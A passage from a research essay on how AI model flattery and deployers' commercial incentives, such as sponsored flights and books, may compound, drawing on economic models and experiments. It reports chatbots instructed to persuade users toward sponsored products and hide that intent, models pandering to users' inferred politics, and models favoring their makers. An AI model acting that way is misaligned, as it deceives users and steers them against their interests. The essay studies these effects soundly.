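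Decent evidence suggests that agreeable answers raise trust. Cheng and colleagues' participants, for example, trusted an endorsing model more. Misleading people doesn't necessarily lower trust. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against. The difference in trust could come from promoting the theory raising trust, debunking it lowering trust, or both.

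There is less evidence on whether people who trust an assistant will follow it on other subjects, which is the question that matters most here. Stated trust may be a poor predictor of whether people follow an assistant, since Cheng and colleagues found that replies participants trusted less swayed them just as much.

### Selling that users can see

Users can also push back, because few people enjoy a sales pitch when they asked for advice. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a food court whose restaurants pay to influence an assistant. When someone asks for spicy food, the assistant can name two suitable cuisines and a local restaurant for each, or it can say that one restaurant is the best in town and that the customer will regret skipping it. Liu and colleagues expect the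 second answer to annoy people, so their system sets how hard each restaurant may push based on the sum of the advertisers' gains and the user's satisfaction. The wish for approval restrains the selling here, even though the customer has no particular restaurant in mind.

A deployer can satisfy this constraint by selling less or by selling less visibly. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what users reward. The study inserted the same ad before an answer, early in it, late in it and after it. People compared these versions in pairs for 258 conversations, with the ad labeled as sponsored in one condition and unlabeled in the other. The paper converts their choices into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so a score of 0.25 means no preference for or against that position.

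Readers disliked an ad at the front of the answer whether it was unlabeled (0.132) or labeled (0.176). They most liked an unlabeled ad when it was woven into the text late in the answer (0.352, against 0.281 for one after the answer), but they preferred a labeled ad after the answer (0.364, against 0.252 for one woven in late). So people who aren't told that a passage is an ad prefer it where it blends in. A deployer that inserted unlabeled ads and trained its model on overall ratings would be teaching the model to hide the ads in its answers.

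Revenue might give the deployer a reason to prefer a different ad position. Readers of the unlabeled versions favored the ad after the answer (0.325) over the blended one (0.199) when asked which they would click if they had to click one. A deployer paid by the click would then want the more separate position, while approval ratings would favor the less honest blended one, which is a kind of offset. With a label, the position after the answer scored highest on both measures.

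Every version in the benchmark contained an ad, so the ratings can't show how much people would have preferred an answer without one. The clicks were hypothetical, and the answer around the ad never changed. The study therefore measures tolerance for an added passage and has little bearing on advice that the sponsor has distorted.

### Advisers who have to be believed

Economists have studied a similar problem in human advisers, who gain nothing from their advice unless the client believes it. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows that an adviser may recommend the wrong option just because it is easier for the client to accept, even when the two agree about which option is best.

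Their example has two projects, which can be thought of as hotels. To the traveler, a new hotel is worth either 1 or 7, and an established one either 4 or 6, with each value equally likely. The adviser knows the true values and gains as much as the traveler from whichever hotel the traveler books. The only conflict is over a third option, staying with a cousin, which is worth 5.2 to the traveler and nothing to the adviser.

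An honest adviser recommends the new hotel only when it is worth 7, so the traveler accepts. When the new hotel is worth 1, the adviser recommends the established one, which is then worth 5 on average. The traveler declines because the cousin's spare room is worth more. The traveler therefore rejects an honest recommendation half the time, which gives the adviser a reason to be dishonest.

In the equilibrium that Che and colleagues describe, when the new hotel is worth 1 and the established one 4, the adviser recommends the new hotel a third of the time, though it is by far the worse of the two. The adviser therefore recommends the established hotel in fewer of its weaker cases, which raises its average value when recommended to exactly 5.2. The traveler is then indifferent between it and the cousin's room, and accepts the recommendation one time in four. Overall, the traveler averages 5.75.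 If the cousin's room had been worth less than 5, the traveler would have accepted honest advice every time and averaged 6.

This is pandering, though it involves no praise or ratings. The favored hotel is the new one, which sounds more convincing when recommended, even though the traveler would have guessed that the established hotel was better, since it is worth 5 on average and the new one 4.

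Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* includes both a commission and a client's leaning in one model, so it bears directly on whether the two compound. The client can take option A, option B or neither. One option is good and the other is worthless, and only the adviser knows which. The adviser earns a commission of c_A if the client takes A and c_B if the client takes B. The good option is worth v_A to the client if it is A and v_B if it is B. A client who takes neither gets a fallback, whose value the adviser doesn't know and which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

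What the adviser can expect from recommending an option is its commission times the chance that the client accepts. If the adviser sometimes recommends A falsely, the client grows suspicious of A and accepts it less often. The false claims settle at the rate that makes both recommendations pay the same. For an adviser with no scruples about lying, and a moderate overall tilt toward A, that rate is

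share of false claims for A when B is better = (c_A × v_A) / (c_B × v_B) − 1

If the commission on A is 30% higher and the client values both options equally, the adviser lies 30% of the time when B is better. The rate is the same if the commissions are equal and the client values A 30% more. If the commission and the client's taste both favor A by 30%, the rate is 1.3 × 1.3 − 1, or 69%, which is more than the 60% from adding the two separate rates. If the commission favors A by 30% and the client's taste favors B by 30%, the two cancel and the adviser always tells the truth. The distortions can therefore compound or offset in this model, and when they compound, they multiply, which is the kind of compounding that trust produces.

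Chung and Harbaugh tested the model in 2011 with 80 business students, half of them advisers and half clients. The table shows results from the later rounds of each treatment, in percent. A false claim is a recommendation of the worse of the two options.

| Treatment | False claims for A | False claims for B | Clients accepted A | Clients accepted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal commissions and tastes | 11 | 10 | 81 | 76 |
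| Adviser earns twice as much on A | 41 | 13 | 45 | 77 |
| Client values A twice as much | 62 | 3 | 58 | 45 |
| Client can't tell which advisers earn more on A: those who do | 56 | 19 | 52 | 72 |
| Client can't tell which advisers earn more on A: those who don't | 13 | 51 | 52 | 72 |

A client's known taste distorted the advice even though the adviser earned the same either way. Taste looks like a stronger influence than the commission, but every group met the treatments in the same order, and the one in which clients' tastes favored one option came last, after the students had practiced lying. Chung and Harbaugh say they did not test the case in which the commission and the client's taste favor different options. No treatment had both favoring the same option either, so the multiplication and the cancellation both remain predictions.

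The bottom row of the table is relevant to Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), which argues that an honest adviser who wants to keep a reputation for honesty will avoid giving the same advice as a biased adviser, even when that advice is right. In the experiment, advisers with no reason to favor A falsely recommended B about half the time, because clients who suspected a commission on A were more willing to accept B. Clients didn't discount these recommendations enough. An assistant would be doing the same thing if it refused to recommend the partner airline on a day when that airline had the best flight. Training on ratings from suspicious users could plausibly teach an assistant to do this, and the user would lose money and the deployer would lose a sale.

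In theory, two distortions can offset each other. Chiba and Leong (2015), in *An example of conflicts of interest as pandering disincentives*, show that making an adviser more biased in one respect can improve the advice by counteracting the urge to pander. Their later *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games* (2023) finds that handing the decision to a biased adviser can even be better.

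These theories assume that clients know or can estimate what the adviser stands to gain. Chung and Harbaugh's clients knew the commissions exactly in two of the treatments that tilted the advice and knew the odds in the other. Most people who use an assistant know far less. A language model also doesn't calculate how often it can get away with lying. But a company that keeps whichever version sells best, as the travel company did with its short answers, could end up with an assistant that behaves as if it did.

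Human advisers outside the laboratory behave roughly as the hotel model predicts when the two pulls agree. In *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent financial advisers trained auditors who posed as clients. Some presented themselves as chasing funds with high recent returns, a mistake that benefits advisers financially, and the advisers tended to encourage it. Others presented diversified, low-fee portfolios, which earn an adviser little, and the advisers pushed them toward actively managed funds with higher fees. These clients resemble the well-informed traveler in the bottom row of the hotel table. Any wish to please them was too weak to stop the advisers from pushing those funds, though it may have softened the push.

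### Steering book buyers

The best evidence on how far an AI adviser can steer real choices comes from Salvi and colleagues, who ran two experiments in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone indifferent to sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

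One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one of these four groups, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. It had no further restrictions in the first of these three, came with a warning and a "Sponsored" label in the second, and had orders to hide its intent in the third.

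| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the unrestricted persuader reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted.

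Switching from search to chat made little difference by itself, so the effect came from the persuasion. The five models didn't differ significantly in how well they persuaded. In Wu and colleagues' flight experiments, by contrast, models given only a suggestion varied greatly. Models seem to differ more in how readily they promote a sponsor than in how well they persuade once told to.

Much of the persuasion consisted of making the other books less appealing. The chatbot praised nearly every sponsored book, but readers were more likely to choose one when it also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Readers also chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot tailored its pitch to them. The models picked these tactics themselves, so the pattern doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

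The label lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues had recruited enough people to detect differences of about 10 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. They also tested the labeled and unlabeled persuaders in separate experiments, a few weeks apart. Other wording may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a label did little to reduce political persuasion on 60 British policy issues, while a different disclosure of the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced it on all 60.

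Concealed persuasion led to 20.5 points fewer sponsored choices than open persuasion, and it reduced the share of people who noticed any bias by only 7.7 points, from 22.3% to 14.6%. At that rate, a deployer gains from concealment only if each customer who notices costs it more than the value of about 2.7 sponsored sales. A bookshop with occasional visitors might not find concealment worthwhile, but an assistant with monthly subscribers has more to lose from each person who feels cheated. The users most able to punish visible selling may therefore be the ones who get hidden selling.

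The results on satisfaction give less support to the idea that a pleasant assistant sells more. People in every chatbot group were more satisfied than people who used search, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it. The group whose chatbot merely listed sponsored books first enjoyed the conversation but chose sponsored books at close to the same rate as the search group. This suggests that satisfaction alone doesn't steer people toward sponsored books. It doesn't refute the trust channel, because that chatbot made no pitch that trust could have made more persuasive.

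Participants could also swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the swap again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points, not a significant change, in the search group. Because about a third of participants had initially kept their book, a 5-point drop is roughly one in seven of them, though Salvi and colleagues call the drops modest.

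These results do not measure harm. The sponsored books were a random sample of a catalog drawn from lists of the decade's best books, so on average they were as good as the rest, and readers lost little by being steered toward them. In the formula for expected harm, the experiment measures the chance that a user follows the advice when doing so is almost harmless. Multiplying 61% by the extra price of a sponsored flight would be a mistake, because people are probably less likely to follow the advice when they can plainly see that it would cost them hundreds of dollars more.

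### Eight weeks of covert argument

The evidence on political persuasion is much less alarming. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, equivalent to 21 points.

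Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a conversation about politics. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

How much of this applies to shopping is debatable. A covert political persuader has to wait for its subject to come up, whereas a traveler who asks which flight to book has already started the conversation the airline is paying for. Lasting effects also matter less in shopping, because a seller needs the effect to last only until the customer pays. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that an AI's effect on political views fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points in the same people months later, which is a steep loss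 for anyone trying to influence an election.

The two experiments also differ in what people wanted beforehand. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against a view the user already held, so any tendency to please the user would have worked against its instructions, as in the middle row of the hotel table. Salvi and colleagues' readers were choosing among thousands of titles, and most probably had no strong leaning for the chatbot to overcome. This may partly explain the gap between 1 point and 34 (the difference between the persuading chatbot and the neutral one). Neither study tested the top row, where the user already leans toward what the deployer is selling and the model predicts the worst advice.

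### Testing the combination

None of these studies varies flattery and steering separately in the same assistant, so the evidence that they compound is indirect. One experiment finds that endorsement raises trust, and another finds that a chatbot can redirect purchases. The claim that added trust makes users easier to steer is an inference from these two results.

Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment could be adapted to test whether the distortions compound or offset. Half of the chatbots would praise the reader's taste, and within each half some would push sponsored books while others stayed neutral. The sponsored books would have to be worse value than the others, so that the harm from choosing one could be measured. If the distortions compound through trust, steering should harm readers more when the chatbot also praises them. Researchers could also ask readers beforehand which kinds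 of book they were leaning toward, to see whether the effect reverses when readers' taste and the sponsor's interest conflict.

Such a test needs more people than a simple comparison because it measures a difference between two differences. A researcher would need about 800 people in each of the four groups to detect a 10-point interaction as reliably as Salvi and colleagues could detect a 10-point gap between two groups of 400. The total, about 3,200, is roughly the number Velez and colleagues recruited.

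## Telling the two sources apart from behavior

Suppose the traveler says they like the look of the $430 flight, and the assistant tells them to book it. The assistant may have recommended that flight for the airline's commission or because the traveler wanted to hear it, and the answer would read the same in both cases. More conversations like this one would not show which, because the commission and the traveler's preference are present in all of them. To learn which matters, someone has to change one and hold the other fixed.

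### Changing one cause at a time

A researcher might first keep the commission on the $430 flight and have half of the simulated travelers say they favor that flight, while the other half favor the 6 a.m. flight with the short connection. An assistant that seeks approval recommends whichever flight the traveler named, while one that serves the deployer recommends the $430 flight to both groups, skewing its advice in the same direction for all users. The researcher then keeps the travelers' words the same and moves the commission to the 6 a.m. flight. If the recommendation changes too, the deployer's stake is affecting it.

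Each change must isolate the motive it tests. A traveler's stated leaning can be good evidence of what suits them, so taking it into account isn't flattery. The researcher can avoid this problem by giving the traveler a mistaken reason for the leaning, such as a belief that the $430 flight lands two hours earlier when the schedule shows it doesn't. An impartial assistant would correct the mistake. The researcher should also pick the sponsor at random, as Wu and colleagues did.

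### Two cues and two scales

An assistant may respond to both causes, so the best design tests every combination. The table gives invented rates at which an assistant recommends the $430 flight.

| | No commission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| **Traveler states no leaning** | 10% | 30% |
| **Traveler leans toward the $430 flight** | 30% | 55% |

The 10% is plain error, since nobody has given the assistant a reason to prefer that flight. Each cue alone adds 20 percentage points. If the effects added up, the two cues together would produce a rate of 50%. The actual rate is 55%, and statisticians call the 5-point difference the interaction.

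The same numbers give the opposite result in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the rate. The four rates become −2.20, −0.85, −0.85 and 0.20. Each cue alone adds 1.35, so adding both to −2.20 gives 0.50, or a rate of 62%. The actual figure of 0.20 is 0.30 lower. Each cue therefore appears to strengthen the other in percentage points but to weaken it in log-odds. On either scale, the distortions still compound in the sense that travelers who face both do worse than travelers who face one.

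Percentage points suit questions about harm, such as which travelers a regulator should protect. If every traveler takes the advice and those who book the flight overpay by $190, a commission costs a group of 100 travelers $3,800 in total when they have no leaning and $4,750 when they lean toward the flight. Log-odds suit questions about how the model reaches its choice, because they have no ceiling. A rate can't go above 100%, so a cue that adds 20 points to a rate of 10% can't add 20 points to a rate of 90%, even if its influence on the model is just as strong. An interaction that reverses direction, such as a commission that raises the rate for undecided travelers and lowers it for the rest, would appear on both scales.

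Interactions are also hard to measure. With 100 conversations per cell, the margin of error on the 5-point interaction would be about 17 points either way. A researcher would need about 2,400 conversations per cell for an 80% chance of detecting it, which is feasible with simulated travelers. For the 20-point effect of either cue alone, 100 per cell is enough.

### Swapping the sponsor or the owner

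Several studies have run the deployer's half of this design. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a shopping agent helps a simulated shopper choose between two products. The shopper's preferences stay fixed while the sponsorship moves from one product to the other. In the 40 main test cases, a mild commercial prompt did not change how often the sponsored product won. A prompt designed as a stress test raised that rate by 30 percentage points.

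The model that made the final choice could not see which product had a sponsor. The sponsor's influence therefore had to come through the agent's conversation with the shopper, for example through which preferences the agent asked about. An auditor who examined only the final step would have found the choice fair, even though it was based on a distorted account of what the shopper wanted.

*Value Leakage* (2026) tests whether models are loyal to their makers. Models estimated the probability that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. The question came with a post that tagged the model's maker, another company or nobody. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimates whether or not the post tagged OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google, mainly in a casually worded version of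 the post. A researcher who used only that version might have concluded that Gemini was biased against its maker.

An assistant can clearly favor its owner even if the owner did nothing to cause it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly models associated company names with "good". Models favored the company behind whichever model they had been told they were, and giving them a false identity reversed the preference. When researchers told them that they were Kingo, a model from a company called Ramp AI, they strongly preferred Ramp AI, which couldn't have caused this because the researchers had invented both the company and the model. The self-promotion that Dubash and Friedler found in rankings of AI providers could have a similar origin, and repeating their test with false identities would help to find out.

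### A choice model with one term missing

Besides comparing rates, Wu and colleagues tried to estimate how much weight each model gives to the customer and to the company. They told models how much money the customer had (from $400 to $200,000) and what commission the booking site would earn (1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price).

Their model begins with what each side gets from a ticket. The customer gets V − c/w, where V is the value of the trip, c is the price and w is the customer's wealth, so the same price hurts a poorer customer more. The company gets B + rc, where B is its ordinary profit on a ticket and r is the commission rate. Wu and colleagues treat V and B as equal for the two flights, so both terms cancel in the comparison. What remains is

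log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c_n − c_s)/w + γrc_s

where c_s is the price of the sponsored flight and c_n is the price of the other one. The baseline α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is the weight on the customer's interest and γ is the weight on the company's. If the flights cost $1,350 and $600, the term multiplied by β is −0.15 for a customer with $5,000 and about −0.004 for one with $200,000. The term multiplied by γ is $135 at a 10% commission. Wu and colleagues then divide each term by its standard deviation to make the two weights comparable.

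The table gives estimates for five models when they reasoned before answering. Like the paper, it shows the baseline as a probability. The fit (McFadden's R²) is zero when wealth and commission predict no better than a constant rate.

| Model | Baseline α | Weight on customer β | Weight on company γ | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.09 | 2.57 | 0.01 | 0.269 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.08 | 0.82 | −0.11 | 0.059 |
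| GPT-5.1 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.101 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.136 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.00 | −0.12 | −0.35 | 0.010 |

For GPT-5.1, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the customer's term multiplies the odds of a sponsored recommendation by about 2.2, compared with about 1.4 for the company's term. Of the 22 models with estimates in the reasoning condition, 20 had a positive weight on the customer. The weight on the company was small and sometimes negative.

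These weights explain little of what the models did, with a fit below 0.14 for 20 of the 22 models. Grok 4.1 Fast's negative weights mean little because it recommended the sponsored flight almost every time in these trials, which left hardly any variation to explain. Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler version with a single weight, λ for the customer and 1 − λ for the company. It fit worse and gave Grok a λ of 1.34, which can't be a share of loyalty because it is greater than 1.

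Maier and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,200 trials. At any given level of wealth, changing the commission moved the sponsored rate by at most 6 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 moved it by 78 to 80 points. If the model had been trying to earn money for the company, a commission 20 times as large should have made a larger difference. It seems to have followed the request to favor sponsors largely regardless of the size of the commission.

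That makes the baseline hard to interpret. Every system prompt in the experiment contained a request to favor named sponsors, so α includes obedience to that request along with any other reason to pick the more expensive flight. Its level also depends on which model scores the answers. In the replication, three models judged the same 1,000 answers and put the sponsored rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than levels, as long as one judge scores all the conditions and makes the same kinds of mistakes in each.

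The equation has no term for what the customer wants to hear, so it cannot detect approval-seeking. The customers in this experiment expressed no preference between the two flights. In the experiment on interrupted purchases, customers always wanted the flight without a sponsor, so their preference also never varied.

The estimate would also have attributed any approval-seeking to the wrong term. A model might recommend the more expensive flight to a rich customer because it guesses the customer would like to hear about it. The estimate would count this as weight on the customer's interest, because either motive would lead the model to recommend that flight more often to richer customers.

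Two more variables would fix this. Let L be 1 if the customer says they lean toward the sponsored flight and 0 if they state no leaning, and let S be 1 if the prompt asks the model to favor the sponsor and 0 if it doesn't. The equation becomes

log-odds = α + β(c_n − c_s)/w + γrc_s + δL + ηS + κLS

Now δ measures the effect of the customer's leaning, η the effect of the sponsorship request, and κ the interaction between the two. If prices, wealth and the commission rate stay constant, their terms become part of the baseline. The earlier two-by-two example then gives a baseline of −2.20, δ = η = 1.35 and κ = −0.30. That example treated the commission and the request to favor the sponsor as one cue. Varying them separately would show whether a model responds to the commission itself or only to the request.

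### A slant that followed the asker

Research on political bias in language models shows what can go wrong when researchers don't vary the user. Many studies have found that the models lean left, and people often take this as evidence that developers built their own politics into the models. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changed only who was asking.

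The main test used the 500 Pew Research Center survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between 14% and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%. When the asker claimed to be an academic auditor, the answers were almost the same as with no information.

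Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that models treat an anonymous questionnaire as coming from a left-leaning researcher. They asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time for an anonymous asker, 87% for a progressive and 19% for a conservative. If they are right, the models' answers change little when the asker identifies as progressive because the models already treat an anonymous asker as left-leaning.

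One objection is that "as a conservative Republican" works as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models expected a left-leaning asker even when the prompt contained no such phrase. They add that the further left a model started, the further right it moved (a correlation of 0.80), and argue that a model following instructions against its own leaning would move less the further left it started.

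The correlation is weak support because it rests on six models and would arise under either explanation if the models all ended up in roughly the same place. Those that started further left would simply have moved further. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some instruction-following probably contributes. The question about what the asker wants is better evidence, though they caution that a model's account of its reasons may not match what produced its answer.

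The leftward lean for anonymous askers also remains partly unexplained. Törnberg and Schimmel tried three askers with no stated politics: an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework and a retiree. These askers moved the models by −0.01 to 0.04 on a measure of distance from Democrats' answers, compared with 0.47 for the conservative asker. If the lean came mainly from pleasing an imagined researcher, presenting the asker as a retiree should have removed much of it. Either the models expect retirees to want left-leaning answers too, or the lean has another source, such as the training text or the developers' choices. Törnberg and Schimmel don't claim that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone can write one.

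Averaging a model's results across users with opposing views gives a rough estimate of the slant it shows all users. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, whose answers shifted the most, the average of the two partisan conditions is between about 50% and 54%, close to an even split. For the model whose answers shifted least, it is between 64% and 68%. This estimate relies on the two introductions having equally strong effects, which nobody has established. A common slant would count as serving the deployer only if the deployer benefited from it.

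*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to crossing a deployer's cue with a user's. In one part of the study, the system prompt gave five models a political persona, and the researchers varied the information the models had about the user. The persona explained 11% to 25% of the variation in the answers' political position, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's cues moved them. Interactions between persona and user accounted for at most 4.2%. The persona mostly set the starting position, and the user's cues moved the answers from there by about the same amount whatever the persona was. If sponsorship works the same way, κ in the extended equation would be small, but the study didn't test this because it involved no commissions or sales.

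The study also shows that testing only one kind of user cue can mislead. Across 13 models, those that shifted most in response to a user's political identity tended to shift least in response to a stated opinion. Kimi K2.5 moved strongly toward the views it predicted from the user's identity, but away from opinions the user stated. A test that used only stated opinions would have made it look unusually independent. When users gave both an identity and an opinion, the combined shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points on a scale from −10 to 10, well below the sum of the separate shifts, which was 6.6 to 10.5 points. The limits of the scale may explain part of that gap.

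### Readers and owners of newspapers

Economists faced the same problem with newspapers. A newspaper may be conservative because its readers are or because its owner is, and reading one newspaper isn't enough to tell which. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) compared 433 American dailies. They measured slant by how often each paper's news pages used phrases favored by one party in Congress. In 2005, for example, congressional Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said them 35 and 195 times, respectively.

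Gentzkow and Shapiro found that, within the same metropolitan area, conservative newspapers sold relatively better in zip codes with more Republican donors. They used this evidence of readers' tastes to estimate the slant that would earn each newspaper the most money. That slant averaged 0.460 on their index, close to the newspapers' actual average of 0.473, so owners as a group were not giving up much profit to promote a view.

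To look for the influence of individual owners, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared newspapers that had the same owner. A company such as the New York Times Company owned newspapers in very different places, so they could hold the owner fixed while the readers changed. Newspapers with the same owner initially resembled each other, with a correlation of 0.29. But owners tend to buy newspapers in neighboring places with similar politics. After they adjusted for the state and for local voting, the correlation fell to 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

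Newspapers might also have shaped their readers' politics, which would make owners look less important than they were. To check this, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted local politics from church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which newspapers are unlikely to have affected. Readers' politics still had about the same effect on slant. They explained about 20% of the variation in slant, or 22% within states, while owners explained about 4%, with a margin of error from zero to about 13%. By the researchers' own benchmark, 63% of the variation in their index may be noise, so readers' politics may account for about half of the real variation.

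Gentzkow and Shapiro themselves cite evidence that owners do matter in some cases. Gilens and Hertzman found that newspapers gave the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favorable coverage if their parent companies stood to gain from it. Other researchers have documented Silvio Berlusconi's influence on Italian media. An index that averages a year's coverage of every subject can miss an owner who intervenes only where money is at stake. For assistants, this suggests testing advice about the products that pay commissions, because an assistant could score well on a general measure of slant or helpfulness and still favor flights that earn the deployer a commission.

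The method only partly transfers to assistants. A newspaper prints much the same edition for everyone, but an assistant answers each user separately, so researchers can study the user's influence by changing a few words in the prompt. The owner's influence is harder to study because a handful of companies run most of the widely used assistants, and they differ in so many ways that researchers can learn little about the effect of ownership by comparing them.

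### When approval is what the deployer wants

Gentzkow and Shapiro separated readers' tastes from owners' politics, but not from owners' profits. In their model, a newspaper maximizes profit by following its readers. They estimate that moving one standard deviation away from the most profitable slant would cost a newspaper about 18% of its variable profit. Their 20% therefore measures both how far newspapers please their readers and how far they serve their owners.

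An assistant that flatters people to keep them subscribing presents the same difficulty. The two-by-two design needs cases in which the deployer gains and the user isn't pleased, or the reverse. A researcher can create these cases for a commission by moving it to another airline. But when the deployer profits from engagement, it gains from the user's approval, and changing the user's leaning can't separate the two. The flattery would change to match the user's leaning, so the test would classify all of it as approval-seeking.

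Wu and colleagues meet a version of this in their own equation. A booking site depends on satisfied customers, so its interest may include a fraction f of the customer's. The estimated weight on the customer then has two parts:

β = β′ + γf

where β′ is concern for the customer that doesn't depend on the company's interest. Behavior reveals the total but not the split, which is why Wu and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound on how far models put the customer first. With GPT-5.1's weights and an f of 0.5, about 0.18 of the 0.81 would be concern for the company.

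A researcher could still vary how much a user's approval is worth to the company by sending identical messages from two accounts, one with a subscription that renews tomorrow and one already paid for the next year. If the assistant flattered the first more, the company's revenue would be the likely reason. But this test would find no difference if the company had trained one flattering model for everybody, which is roughly what happened with GPT-4o. The researcher would then have to know about the company's decisions to judge, as in the earlier tests of source, whether the flattery would continue if it earned nothing.

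### Effects are easier to establish than aims

A more general result limits what anyone can infer about aims from behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to work out the person's goal. The paper describes behavior as the product of a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into actions and includes all of the person's skill and irrationality.

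Any goal is compatible with the behavior, given a suitable planner. Someone who keeps missing trains may want to arrive on time and plan badly, or may want to be late and plan well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. If a goal and planner fit the behavior, so does the opposite goal with a planner that always chooses the worst means, and that pair takes hardly any longer to describe. An assistant that recommends the $430 flight could be competently seeking the commission, or it could be trying to avoid the commission and always choosing the worst means. People reject the second explanation because of assumptions they bring to the case, such as that a well-tested product doesn't reliably achieve the opposite of its aim.

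The proof concerns human preferences, and applying it to an assistant is an analogy. More experiments would not overcome its result, since it already assumes complete knowledge of behavior. The proof doesn't undermine the two-by-two design, because that design estimates how the recommendation changes when the commission or the leaning changes. This is the causal influence that Qiu and Mei define, and estimating it requires no assumption about what the assistant wants. The problem arises when someone infers from "the commission raised the rate by 20 points" that "the assistant is loyal to the company".

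### Products, model internals and company records

Researchers who study a model through its API can write the system prompt themselves, so they can add or remove a sponsor, but the commercial stake is invented. On the consumer product the stake is real, but researchers can change only the user. Results from one may not carry over to the other. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the API and consumer versions of ChatGPT displayed different websites as sources. The same was true of Gemini, whose two versions had only 14.8% of their displayed source sites in common. The logged-out ChatGPT site also didn't disclose which model was answering.

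Changes in the business can vary the deployer's real stake instead. OpenAI extended ads to 31 European markets in August 2026. A researcher who had been asking the same shopping questions there and in countries without ads could check whether answers changed only where ads arrived. The researcher would have to allow for chance. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated each question, 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the assistant, got answers that called a product the best on some runs but not on others.

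Looking inside the model might help with cases that behavior leaves open. If researchers found a pattern of internal activity for sponsorship like the one Yang and colleagues found for agreement, they could suppress each pattern separately and see which change removed the recommendation of the $430 flight. Wu and colleagues note that steering a model this way would first require finding the sponsored products or companies among its internal features, which is technically challenging. Even a clear result could show that a tendency to agree produced the flattery, but not why the company released a version that flatters.

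Company records could show which source produced a behavior, because they show what the company measured, what its staff warned about and which version it chose. Most of what outsiders know about GPT-4o's flattery came from OpenAI's own account and from employees who talked to reporters. European regulation may provide information more regularly. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits and gives researchers access to data. An auditor who could read the test results that decided a release would see whether the flattering version was chosen because users rated it higher, because they came back more often, or both.

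## Retraining and reprompting the assistant

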